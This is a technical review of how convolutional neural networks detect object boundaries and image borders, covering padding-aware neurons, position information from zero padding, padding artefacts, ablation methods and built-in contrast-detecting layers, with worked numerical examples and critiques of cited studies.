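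The extra response began about 50 milliseconds after the image appeared, early enough to suggest that it did not depend on feedback from higher areas. To check, the researchers cut out patches the size of the receptive field and showed them on a plain grey background. Patches with a marked boundary still produced stronger responses than patches of equal contrast without one, by more than 20% at some sites. V1 neurons must therefore respond to something within the patch that distinguishes the boundaries of objects from other edges. A further increase came later and did depend on the surroundings.

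The researchers then asked whether a convolutional network could account for the result. They used the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, which they considered the best available predictor of V1 responses to photographs. The monkeys' neurons still responded more to boundaries than to other places where this model gave the same output. The same was true when the researchers matched the output of a classical model of V1's complex cells. In an example photograph, the places where VGG-19's output was highest did not line up well with the boundaries people had marked.

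This counts against VGG-19 as a model of V1, but it doesn't test VGG-19's individual neurons, because the comparison used one combined output from one layer. A few neurons that favour object boundaries could go unnoticed among hundreds that do not. A fair equivalent would sort positions in the same photographs by local contrast and compare each neuron's activations at marked and unmarked places. No convolutional network appears to have passed such a test, and few researchers, if any, seem to have tried it. The result with isolated patches suggests that a feedforward network could pass in principle, since the useful information is inside a small receptive field.

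Related tests on networks have had mixed results. Doshi (2025) studied contour integration, the ability to link separate, aligned pieces of edge into one outline. Feedforward networks trained in the usual way to recognise objects did not do this as people do, but they learned to with further training. The network was AlexNet, according to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, a news article about the study. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) describes a network designed to detect illusory contours, which people see where two sets of stripes meet out of line. Earlier work had also found responses to illusory contours in PredNet, which was not designed to detect them. All of these tests used artificial patterns, so none shows that a network's neurons favour the boundaries people mark in photographs over equally strong edges elsewhere.

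## Which neurons detect the border of the image?

In 2023, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found padding aware neurons (PANs) in all three networks they examined. PANs made up about 2% of the neurons with kernels of 3×3 or larger. That figure is rough because it depends on an arbitrary threshold and a test that works badly for small feature maps. There is much stronger evidence that zero padding gives a network information about position, but most of it concerns whole layers rather than single neurons.

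### Why an off-centre kernel is not enough

The kernel (−2, 1, 1) sums to zero, so it outputs 0 inside a row of ones. At the zero-padded left end, it covers the values 0, 1, 1 and outputs 2. At the right end, it covers 1, 1, 0 and outputs −1, which a ReLU sets to 0.

| Row of pixels | Output with zero padding, before ReLU |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, −1 |

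On the uniform row, this neuron looks like a detector for the left image border. Its strongest contrast is between its first and second weights. When the kernel sits at the left end of the row, the first weight falls on the padding and the second on the image. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expected a PAN to have this kind of off-centre kernel.

But the second row gives the same output of 2 in the middle of the picture. As the kernel slides over the edge, there is one position where the edge falls between its first two weights, just as the padding did. No choice of weights lets a first-layer neuron distinguish a padded zero from a black pixel, but only the padding appears in every image. A researcher therefore has to compare the neuron's whole distribution of activations at the border with its distribution elsewhere to tell a border detector from an edge detector.

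Neurons in later layers can better distinguish the border from edges in the picture, because they receive many maps and padding sets all of them to zero at the same place. Suppose that map A is 1 where the picture is bright and 0 where it is dark, and map B is the reverse. A neuron applies the kernel (−1, 0, 0) to both maps and has a bias of 1. Inside the picture, exactly one of the two maps is 1 at each position, so the neuron outputs 1 − 1 = 0, even at edges. At the left end, the kernel covers padding, where both maps are 0, so the neuron outputs 1 − 0 = 1. Neurons in a depthwise layer can't do this, because each receives only one map.

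### Padding as a signal of position

A convolutional layer can carry information about where in an image a pattern lies, even though it applies the same weights everywhere. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed this in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, using a network with one 5×5 kernel with zero padding, a ReLU, and global max-pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in the whole map. The network learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right of an image, though the patch itself was the same.

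For example, the maximum of a convolution's output can be enough to tell which end of a row a bright pixel is on. The kernel (1, 0, 0) copies each pixel one place to the right. If the row is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and its maximum is 1. If the row is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, the copy of the bright pixel falls outside the output and the maximum is 0.

This neuron doesn't respond to padding, which has the same value as the dark background. The information comes from a sum that the network never computes. A network's ability to locate a pattern therefore doesn't show that it contains border-aware neurons.

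Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many sums each pixel enters. For six pixels and a kernel of three weights, the counts are:

| Zeros added at each end | Sums that each pixel enters |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| One | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Two | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Adding two zeros at each end, called full convolution, treats all pixels equally but makes the map grow at every layer. Circular padding, which fills each end with pixels from the opposite end, also equalises the counts but puts unrelated parts of the picture side by side. Full convolution supplies the missing sums but keeps the zeros, so the kernel (−2, 1, 1) would still give 2 at the left end of a row of ones.

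To find out how far from the border this information reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels. They placed each one in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square, then surrounded the square with a black frame up to 512 pixels wide. They tested three networks:

- BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide
- ResNet-18
- DenseNet-121

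All three networks could identify the corner when the frame was narrow. BagNet-33 failed once the frame was wide, but ResNet-18 still succeeded with a frame of 128 pixels. In a standard 224×224 image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border.

Networks trained on the task from the beginning handled the widest frames. The comparison between networks with frozen convolutional weights is more relevant to ordinary classifiers. Weights from ImageNet training worked at greater distances than random weights did, so ImageNet training had evidently produced kernels that carry position further into the image, even though this was not a training objective.

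Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tried to read position directly from networks trained on ImageNet. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152, took feature maps from five depths, and trained a single 3×3 convolutional layer to turn these maps into a fixed picture, such as a smooth ramp from left to right. The target was the same for every image, so the image's content was no help. They also trained the same layer on raw pixels as a control. The table gives the rank correlation between the layer's output and the target, where 1 is perfect:

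| Target and test images | Raw pixels | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, photographs | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Left to right, black images | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Left to right, noise | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Top to bottom, photographs | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Top to bottom, black images | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Top to bottom, noise | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Repeated stripes were a harder target, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53 for photographs.

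The black images are the best evidence that the position information comes from padding. In a photograph, sky and ground hint at height, which may explain the control's 0.13, but a black image has no such cues. Without padding, a uniform image would produce uniform feature maps at every depth, so the high correlations must come from the padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by a partly different team, supports this. It found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, that networks without padding do not, and that the information can help or harm performance on real tasks.

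Later work confirmed this in other kinds of network. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) replaced the visual input of a network that predicts how objects move with synthetic inputs, including all zeros and all ones, and compared four kinds of padding. The kinds that did not convey position copied values from the edge of the map, so a uniform map stayed uniform.

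*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the theory, an ideal model compares each noisy patch with patches from its training images. If a patch overlaps the padding, the model needs to consider only training patches from matching places near the border. The noise makes the padding identifiable, because padded values are always exactly zero and noisy pixels almost never are. In a clean photograph, black areas can be identical to padding.

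All these results are about a network's features as a group. A trained read-out can combine weak information about position from hundreds of neurons, none of which would look like a border detector by itself.

### Border artefacts and blind spots

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) investigated padding after a traffic-light detector found a clearly visible light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, when the light had moved slightly up or down. The detector computed its features with MobileNet-v1. When the researchers averaged its feature maps over many road scenes, they saw straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

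To find the source, they gave the network an image of zeros and averaged the maps within each layer. The first layer's average map was uniform because its padding had the same value as the image. The second layer's map was uniform except for a frame one pixel wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. In later layers, the frame grew thicker and broke into several lines, and by the eighth it was spreading inwards. The frame first appears in the second layer because the first layer's biases turn the blank image into nonzero maps, which differ from the second layer's zero padding.

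The lines had created a blind spot, a band near the top of the image where the network tended to predict background regardless of what was there. A highly visible traffic light in the band received a detection score of only 7%. Shifting the scene up or down raised the score well above the cut-off.

Alsallakh and colleagues then switched to mirror padding, which fills the area outside the border with a reflection of the pixels just inside it. This largely removed the lines, and the network could detect lights in the former blind spot. After retraining with mirror padding, the detector's average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%, counting a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half. With a required overlap of 20%, it rose from 80.2% to 83.2%. Padding can thus noticeably affect the detection of objects far from the image border.

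They also found that many networks apply padding unevenly. For example, six pixels with one zero added at each end make eight values. A kernel of width three that moves two places at a time covers the first to third values, then the third to fifth, then the fifth to seventh. It never reaches the eighth, the zero on the right, so only the padding on the left is used. With seven pixels there are nine values, and the kernel reaches both zeros.

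ResNet and MobileNet have five layers that halve the map in this way. They use the padding evenly only if the image's sides are one pixel longer than a multiple of 32, such as 225. At 224, the usual size for ImageNet, these layers effectively pad only the top and left. Several ResNets trained at 224 had clearly lopsided average kernels near these layers, and retraining at 225 made the kernels much more symmetrical. Training at 225 also raised the accuracy of all five networks tested, though only by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Training two of them at 226 brought no further gain, which suggests that the improvement came from using the padding evenly rather than from the larger image.

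Alsallakh and colleagues point out that the earlier studies of position also used image sizes that cause uneven padding, which may explain part of those studies' results. Uneven padding can't explain all of them, because Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network located the patch without it.

Speed may explain why zero padding is popular. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, it can make training and use up to 50% faster than the alternatives. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead attribute its popularity to better results when the training and test images come from the same source, but the figures in *Mind the Pad* don't support this. A ResNet-18 reached 70.3% with circular padding and 69.9% with zeros, and a ResNet-50 reached 76.6% with a method that treats the padding as missing data and 76.2% with zeros.

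A network can also learn to correct for its padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested networks that increase the resolution of images. It compared padding with zeros or copied edge pixels to a method that predicts the missing pixels from those inside the image. Zeros are by far the worst estimate of what lies beyond the border, yet the error near the border was about equally large with every method. The overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which the researchers take as support for the idea that compensating for zeros uses some of the network's capacity. A slight difference in one architecture is weak evidence, and they did not trace the compensation to particular neurons.

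### How to find padding aware neurons

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for single neurons that detect the border by running a batch of Caltech101 photographs through each network and sorting every neuron's activations into five groups. Four groups held the activations from the top row, bottom row, left column and right column of the feature map, with each corner counted in two of them. The fifth, called the centre, held the rest.

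They compared the groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of a group's activations that are no higher than x. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two groups' shares:

KS = max over all x of | F_border(x) − F_centre(x) |

It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution, and 1 if every activation in one group is below every activation in the other.

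A neuron has to pass two comparisons. In the first, a border must differ from the whole centre, with a KS above 0.5. Edge detectors can pass this too, because every position along a padded border contains an edge and most positions in the centre do not. The second comparison therefore uses only the most extreme activations in the centre. If the border group has k values, the researchers kept the k highest values from the centre and tested whether the border's were higher still:

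KS⁺ = max over all x of ( F_highest(x) − F_border(x) )

A PAN may respond weakly at the border, so they also kept the k lowest values and tested whether the border's were lower. One of these two scores must also be high. They reasoned that the centre of a picture should contain at least as many edges as one border, so its k most extreme activations should come mostly from edges.

Suppose one border gives the activations 2, 3, 3, 3 and the centre gives 96 zeros and 1, 1, 2, 2. The second comparison uses only the centre's four highest values, 1, 1, 2, 2, because the border has four values.

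| x | Border, share up to x | Whole centre, share up to x | Centre's four highest, share up to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest gap between the border and the whole centre is 0.98, at x = 1. The largest gap between the border and the centre's four highest values is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, at x = 2. Both scores exceed 0.5, so the neuron is a PAN.

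Now suppose the centre's four highest activations are all 3. The first score is still 0.96, but the second is 0 because those four activations are never below the border's values. This neuron responds to edges inside the picture at least as strongly as to the border, so the procedure classes it as a possible edge detector. Neuron 46 in one of ResNet-50's middle layers is a real example, with scores of 0.53 and 0.

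### How many there are and which borders they detect

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues applied the procedure to versions of ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) pretrained on ImageNet. The weights they name for ResNet-50 are those of a ResNet-101, but the 17 layers they list match ResNet-50. They left out neurons with 1×1 kernels, which never cover padding.

| Network | PANs | Share of the neurons examined |
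|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

Most neurons scored far from the threshold. In the first and last few layers of ResNet-50, the average score in the first comparison was between 0.1 and 0.3.

PANs were spread very unevenly across many depths. In ResNet-50, 16 of the 81 were in the tenth layer examined and 30 in the sixteenth, while many layers had one or none. The highest proportion was in the second layer examined in MobileNetV3, where 31% of the neurons were PANs, though that was only five neurons. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that information about the border gets mixed with other signals after a few layers, so the network has to detect the border again in some later layers. Their counts are compatible with this idea but don't test it.

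They also recorded which borders each PAN detected:

| Borders detected | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 10 | 47 | 7 |
| Bottom only | 32 | 90 | 24 |
| Left only | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Right only | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Top and bottom | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Left and right | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Other combinations | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 81 | 193 | 58 |

About three quarters of the border-aware neurons detect a single border. The breakdown for MobileNetV3 totals 193 neurons, but the paper's main count for that network is 138. The same mismatch appears in both the published paper and the preprint by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues. In the text, 193 is also the total for ResNet-50 at a threshold of 0.4. The researchers may have mixed up results from two thresholds or two networks, but the paper doesn't settle this. The breakdown for MobileNetV3 is therefore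 less reliable than the other two.

Two ResNet-50 neurons show how varied PANs can be. Neuron 67, in an early layer, has unusually high activations on the left border and somewhat lower ones on the right. Some edges in the picture also activate it, but less strongly. At the top and bottom borders it behaves as it does in the centre. Neuron 41, in a later layer, has unusually low activations on all four borders. On the left and right borders its activations cluster around two values, −10 and −4, because it reacts especially strongly in the corners.

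As a check, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zeros with reflect padding, a form of mirror padding that doesn't repeat the outermost pixel. On a row of ones, reflect padding adds another one at each end, so the kernel (−2, 1, 1) gives 0 everywhere. Likewise, the activations of neurons 41 and 67 at the border could no longer be distinguished from those in the centre. This is convincing evidence that these two neurons were responding to the zeros. However, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues show this check for only a few examples and don't require a neuron to pass it to count as a PAN.

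### Neurons that detect the border from a distance

Some neurons respond to the border without covering any padding. Neuron 158 of ResNet-50 is most active along the second row from the top. Its kernel is 3×3, so there it covers the first three rows of its input and no padding. The information about the border must have come from earlier layers. The response disappears with reflect padding. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call such neurons downstream PANs, and they call neurons that react directly to the padding around their own input nascent PANs.

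Two layers are enough to make a downstream PAN. In this example, the first layer applies the kernel (−2, 1, 1) and a ReLU to a zero-padded row of six ones, which gives 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The second layer applies the kernel (1, 0, 0), which copies each value one place to the right and gives 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. The second neuron is active only at the second position, where its own kernel covers no padding.

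The procedure can't find neuron 158, because it treats the second position as part of the centre. The neuron scored 0.66 in the first comparison and 0 in the second, the same pattern as an ordinary edge detector. The published counts therefore leave out an unknown number of downstream PANs. Adding the second and third rows as separate groups would find some of them.

The counts may also include some downstream PANs by mistake. In any layer after the first, the outermost row of a feature map depends on the padding in that layer and all earlier ones. A neuron could be active there because of a signal from an earlier PAN, without responding specifically to its own layer's padding. Using reflect padding in every layer removes both causes at once. Separating them would require changing the padding only in the neuron's own layer.

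### How reliable are the counts?

The threshold of 0.5 has no special justification, and lowering it to 0.4 raises ResNet-50's total from 81 to 193, according to the paper's text. There is also no estimate of how many neurons would pass by chance. One could get this baseline by applying the procedure to a network trained with reflect padding, or by treating an interior row as a border.

Small feature maps are a more serious problem, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge. In a map 56 positions wide, the centre has 54 × 54 = 2,916 positions, and the 56 highest activations are its top 2%. In a map 7 positions wide, the centre has 25 positions, and the seven highest activations are its top 28%, so they will often include places with no edge.

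The size of the map can change how a neuron is classified. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at every position of one border, 3 at 12% of the positions in the centre and 0 everywhere else. In the larger map, about 350 central positions have an activation of 3, so the 56 highest are all 3, the second score is 0 and the neuron is classified as an edge detector. In the smaller map, only three central positions have an activation of 3, so the seven highest are 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0. The second score is then 4/7 ≈ 0.57, and the same neuron is classified as a PAN.

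For a standard 224×224 image, the last three ResNet-50 layers examined produce 7×7 feature maps, and they contain 40 of the network's 81 PANs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues offer three possible reasons why late layers have so many: these layers have more neurons, the test is less reliable there, or the border matters to the final prediction. The example suggests that unreliability alone could account for many of these PANs. The evidence for PANs in earlier layers is stronger.

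The KS statistic also does not measure how large a difference in activation is. If a neuron's activation were always 3.1 at the border and never more than 3.0 elsewhere, both scores would be 1. A neuron can therefore count as a PAN even if its activation at the border is barely unusual.

The result also depends on the photographs. On a uniform row, the output of the averaging kernel (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) drops at both ends, so this blurring filter would pass both comparisons. In photographs with dark areas, the lowest central values would fall well below most border values, and the filter would correctly fail the second comparison. But some maps deep in a network may have no such dark areas for the images in the batch, and a neuron that merely blurs such a map could still pass.

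Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that their method can only find edge detectors for straight vertical or horizontal edges. This hardly matters for the four sides of an image, but the method would miss neurons that detect corners. A neuron that responded only in the top-left corner would be active at one of the 56 positions along the top row, far too few to produce a high score.

The figure of 2% applies only to neurons with kernels of 3×3 or larger. In its discussion, the paper estimates that PANs account for at least 1.5 to 3% of all filters in deep convolutional networks. This estimate goes beyond the data, because most of ResNet-50's 26,560 convolutional neurons have 1×1 kernels, and the 81 PANs are only about 0.3% of the total.

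### Why are bottom-border neurons the most common?

Neurons that detect only the bottom border are the largest group in all three networks. They make up 40% of the total in ResNet-50 and 41% in GoogLeNet. The paper doesn't explain this.

Uneven padding is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because it should have the opposite effect. At the usual image size, the layers that halve the feature map in ResNet and MobileNet have effective padding only at the top and left. If the neurons had adapted to that, top and left detectors should be more common. Also, only a few layers have this uneven padding.

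The way people take photographs may matter more. Pictures have a natural top and bottom, and networks usually train on left-right mirror images but not on upside-down ones, so vertical position is more informative than horizontal. Consistent with this, ResNet-50 has 50 PANs for the top, bottom or both and 22 for the left, right or both, while GoogLeNet has 38 and 13. But the greater usefulness of vertical position would favour top detectors as much as bottom ones.

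Some bottom-border neurons may respond to the content of the photographs rather than to the border. The lower edge of a photograph often shows grass, floor or a tabletop, so a neuron that responds to such surfaces could have unusual activations along the bottom row. On a small feature map, it could pass both comparisons. Turning the photographs upside down would help separate the two cases. A neuron that responds to the padding should still be active along the bottom row, while one that responds to grass should become active along the top.

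## Do networks use these neurons?

There is good evidence that networks use individual neurons that detect objects, but much less that they use neurons that detect edges, contrast or the image border. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed the padding of ResNet-50's padding aware neurons (PANs) and found that the network's confidence in most classes shifted, although very few of its predictions changed. Their choice of comparison group also made it likely that PANs would have the larger effect. Other researchers have improved networks' accuracy by adding contrast-detecting layers, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on such neurons.

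### What removing a neuron shows

The neurons that respond most strongly are not always the ones that affect the output most. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives an example from ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, switching off components that were active for a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class.

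*LINE* (2026) used an image generator to remove a volcano or a steam train from photographs, and the ResNet-50 neurons labelled with those concepts almost stopped responding. Because this test changed the images rather than the neurons, it is evidence about what activates the neurons but doesn't show whether the network's answer depends on them.

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a neuron by altering the neuron's activation and measuring the change in the output. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over the training data.

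Either kind of ablation can produce activations that never occurred in training. Suppose a neuron's activation a is always between 5 and 7, with an average of 6, and a neuron in the next layer outputs max(0, 5 − a). The second neuron normally outputs 0. Setting a to 0 makes it output 5, which the later layers have never received from it, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting a to 6 avoids the problem. But if a border-aware neuron gives 2 along the border and 0 elsewhere, mean ablation puts a small positive value at every position, which is also unfamiliar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing such interventions on many inputs and comparing them with controls.

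Ablation can also miss a neuron that the network does use. Suppose two neurons both output 1 at an edge, and the later layers compute

max(0, a₁ + a₂) − max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The result is 1 with either or both neurons and 0 with neither. Removing one neuron at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. Neuron Shapley, a method the survey also covers, accounts for such interactions by estimating a neuron's average effect over different combinations of removed neurons. In this example, the average effect is 0.5 for each neuron.

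### Removing object neurons

Bau and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They set the chosen neurons to zero and did not retrain the network. For each type of scene, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, a test on which guessing gives 50%. They ranked the layer's 512 neurons by the damage each removal did on training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images. The results for ski resorts were:

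| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons already had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

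This is strong evidence of use because the damage is so specific. If the unfamiliar zeros had simply disrupted the network, accuracy for other scenes should have fallen too. But the researchers picked these neurons for their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. To test whether a network uses its edge or border neurons, one has to choose neurons by what they respond to and then measure the effect.

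Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. They chose the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity best matched the trees in its pictures. Removing these neurons reduced the total area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had been.

Early edge detectors would be harder to test this way. Almost every class of object has edges, so removing edge detectors should hurt performance on most classes, as would a general disruption of the network. The choice of comparison group therefore matters more.

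### Changing the padding of PANs

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used a gentler intervention than setting neurons to zero. They took the trained ResNet-50 and switched some of its neurons from zero padding to reflect padding, again without retraining. In the examples they show, this makes a PAN's activations at the border look like those in the centre. They compared the original network with three altered versions:

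- one with reflect padding for the 81 PANs
- one with reflect padding for 81 randomly chosen neurons that were not PANs, with the same number from each layer
- one with reflect padding for all neurons

They ran the networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each class c, they computed

odds(c) = Σᵢ M_altered(i)[c] / Σᵢ M_original(i)[c]

Here M(i)[c] is the probability that a network assigns to class c for image i. The result is a ratio of total probabilities, despite its name. If the original network's total probability were split equally among the 1,000 classes, the total for one class would be 50, and odds of 0.91 would reduce it to 45.5.

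Changing the PANs multiplied the odds by between 0.91 (for "drum") and 1.10 (for "cheetah"). The odds rose by more than about 7% for 12 classes, all animals except "sliding door". They fell by a similar amount for 25 classes, such as "candle", "backpack" and "stethoscope", none of which are animals. At a threshold of 5%, 94 of the 99 classes whose odds rose were specific kinds of animal, and the English foxhound was the only animal among the 111 whose odds fell.

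Such a clean split is very unlikely to be due to chance. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the network treats padding as evidence against animals. They suggest, without testing either idea, that photographers may frame animals more carefully, or that the network uses the border as a reference point to memorise difficult training images.

A simpler possibility is that changing the PANs slightly shifted the scores of all animals relative to everything else. That would produce the same split even if the network had learned nothing about padding and cheetahs in particular. The third version of the network, in which the padding of every neuron was changed, is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The PANs lost their border signal in that version too, and the odds changed more, but no kind of class tended to gain or lose. The researchers attribute the larger changes to noise,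 which may also have hidden the pattern.

The effect on individual images was small. The researchers ranked the images by the total change in their 1,000 class scores, measured before the network converts scores to probabilities. Among the 5,000 most affected images, the predicted class changed for only 67, or 1.3%. The network misclassified all of the 30 most affected images before the change and gave them the same wrong labels afterwards. The 5,000th image had a total change of about 4, an average of 0.004 per class, so it is unsurprising that few predictions changed. Some of the other 45,000 images may also have changed class, since a small change in scores can alter a close decision. We can't tell from the 67 changes whether the network became more or less accurate.

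### Was the comparison fair?

The random neurons had far less effect than the PANs. Only a few classes changed noticeably, and only about 13 images had a total score change of 4 or more, compared with about 5,000 for the PANs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues take this as evidence that PANs matter more than other neurons.

But they had selected PANs because they respond distinctively at the border. Changing the padding is therefore bound to change PANs more than typical neurons, whatever either group contributes to the output. For example, suppose that each of two neurons feeds a class score directly:

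| Neuron | At the border, zero padding | At the border, reflect padding | Weight | Change in class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Randomly chosen neuron | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

The PAN appears twice as influential, although its activation gets a tenth of the weight in the network. The experiment shows that the PANs' weights are not all negligible, but not that the network relies on PANs more than on other neurons.

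Taking the random neurons from the same layers as the PANs was sensible, because many PANs are in late layers whose feature maps are only seven positions wide. In those maps, 24 of the 49 positions lie along the border, so a change in padding can affect nearly half the map. In a map 56 positions wide, it directly affects only 7%. Matching the layers accounts for this difference, but not for how much each activation changes.

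A better control group would be non-PAN neurons whose activations change by a similar amount when the padding changes. The neurons that the detection procedure classes as possible edge detectors are candidates, since they also respond to padding. If changing them affected the output less than changing PANs, the difference could not be due simply to the size of the change in activation. Repeating the comparison with many control groups would also show how much the result depends on which neurons are chosen. In the random group, 12 of the 13 most affected images were ones the network wrongly labelled "tench", a kind of fish, which seems peculiar to that group.

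Another test would swap the top and bottom rows of a PAN's feature map, which would give the network the wrong location for the border without changing the neuron's average activation. If the output hardly changed, the network would probably be using the amount of activation and not its position.

A recent test on a vision transformer has a similar problem. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained a probe, a simple read-out, to estimate distances in a scene from the network's features. Removing the direction that the probe relied on increased its error by 49 to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction increased it by less than 1%. The error was bound to rise, because the probe had been trained to use that direction. The test shows which direction carries the depth information used by the probe, but not whether the transformer uses that information for its own task.

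No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the padding experiment with a better control or to have removed individual edge or contrast neurons from an ordinary convolutional classifier. In the closest recent test, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed border-ownership units from the video-prediction network PredNet and matched some of the comparison groups by response strength.

### Training with different padding

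Another approach is to train networks with different kinds of padding from the start, which avoids giving a trained network unfamiliar activations. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) did this with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*. They studied adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image meant to make a network mislabel it.

No padding method was best in every case. After ordinary training, zero padding gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images, though with the usual 3×3 kernels its lead was less than 0.2 percentage points. It also usually gave the best resistance to weak attacks. When training included attacked images, reflect padding or copied edge pixels often did better, depending on the attack and the kernel size. Several attacks also changed the pixels at the image border by unusually large or small amounts.

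Removing all padding lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.3% to 87.2%, partly because feature maps then shrink at every layer, a problem unrelated to the border. Enlarging the images first brought accuracy back to 89.7%, although resistance to most attacks fell sharply. The paper gives identical results for enlarging the images and for extending them with generated surroundings, so one set may be a copying error. It seems that a network can classify these small, centred images almost as well without a padding signal.

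Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that less carefully centred images might give different results. Their experiment also compares whole networks, each of which could develop different neurons to suit its padding, so the results cannot show how much any network relied on border-aware neurons.

### Building contrast detectors in

Researchers have also designed layers that respond to contrast and tested whether they improve networks. *Surround Modulation* (Hasani, Soleymani Baghshah and Aghajan, 2019) applied a fixed 5×5 centre-surround kernel to half the feature maps from a network's first layer. The kernel weakens the response to areas of constant activation.

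Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, used both on-centre and off-centre kernels. They split some early layers into two parallel paths and added the output of one kernel to each path. (Ramin Hasani, a member of this team, and Hosein Hasani, who led the 2019 work, are different people.)

*A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a replacement for the first layer. With k for a learned kernel, x for the image and k′ for an enlarged copy of k with its signs reversed, the output is

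max(0, k ∗ x) − α · max(0, k′ ∗ x)

The first term is the "push" and the second is the "pull", and α sets the strength of the pull. Noise tends to activate both kernels, so the pull removes some of the false response. The network learns only k, which determines k′.

The table gives the main results. The small networks in the ImageNet tests had seven convolutional layers and learned 100 classes from 500 photographs each. The NORB images show toys under six kinds of lighting. Hasani and colleagues trained networks on one kind and tested them on the others, and the NORB figures are averages over all six choices of training lighting.

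| Built-in layer | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surround modulation | 100 ImageNet classes, small network | 41.0% | 43.8% |
| Surround modulation | NORB, unfamiliar lighting | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| On-off paths | 100 ImageNet classes, small network | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| On-off paths | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-34 | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| On-off paths | Negatives of handwritten digits | 29.0% | 93.9% |
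| Push-pull | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Push-pull | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise (variance 0.005), WideResNet | 48.6% | 63.2% |

The gains on ordinary photographs are modest, and the push-pull layer does slightly worse on them. The gains are larger on images that differ from the training images in lighting, polarity or noise. The gain on negatives follows partly from the design, because the on-centre kernel responds to a negative exactly as the off-centre kernel responds to the original. The designed neurons in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* gained on negatives for a related reason.

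Both centre-surround studies included controls. In the 2019 study, an additional layer with learned kernels gave at most 41.3%, and a random kernel with similar statistics gave 41.0%, no better than the baseline. In the 2021 study, adding shortcut connections without centre-surround kernels gave at most 42.1%. The arrangement of the weights therefore seems to matter, not just the extra computation.

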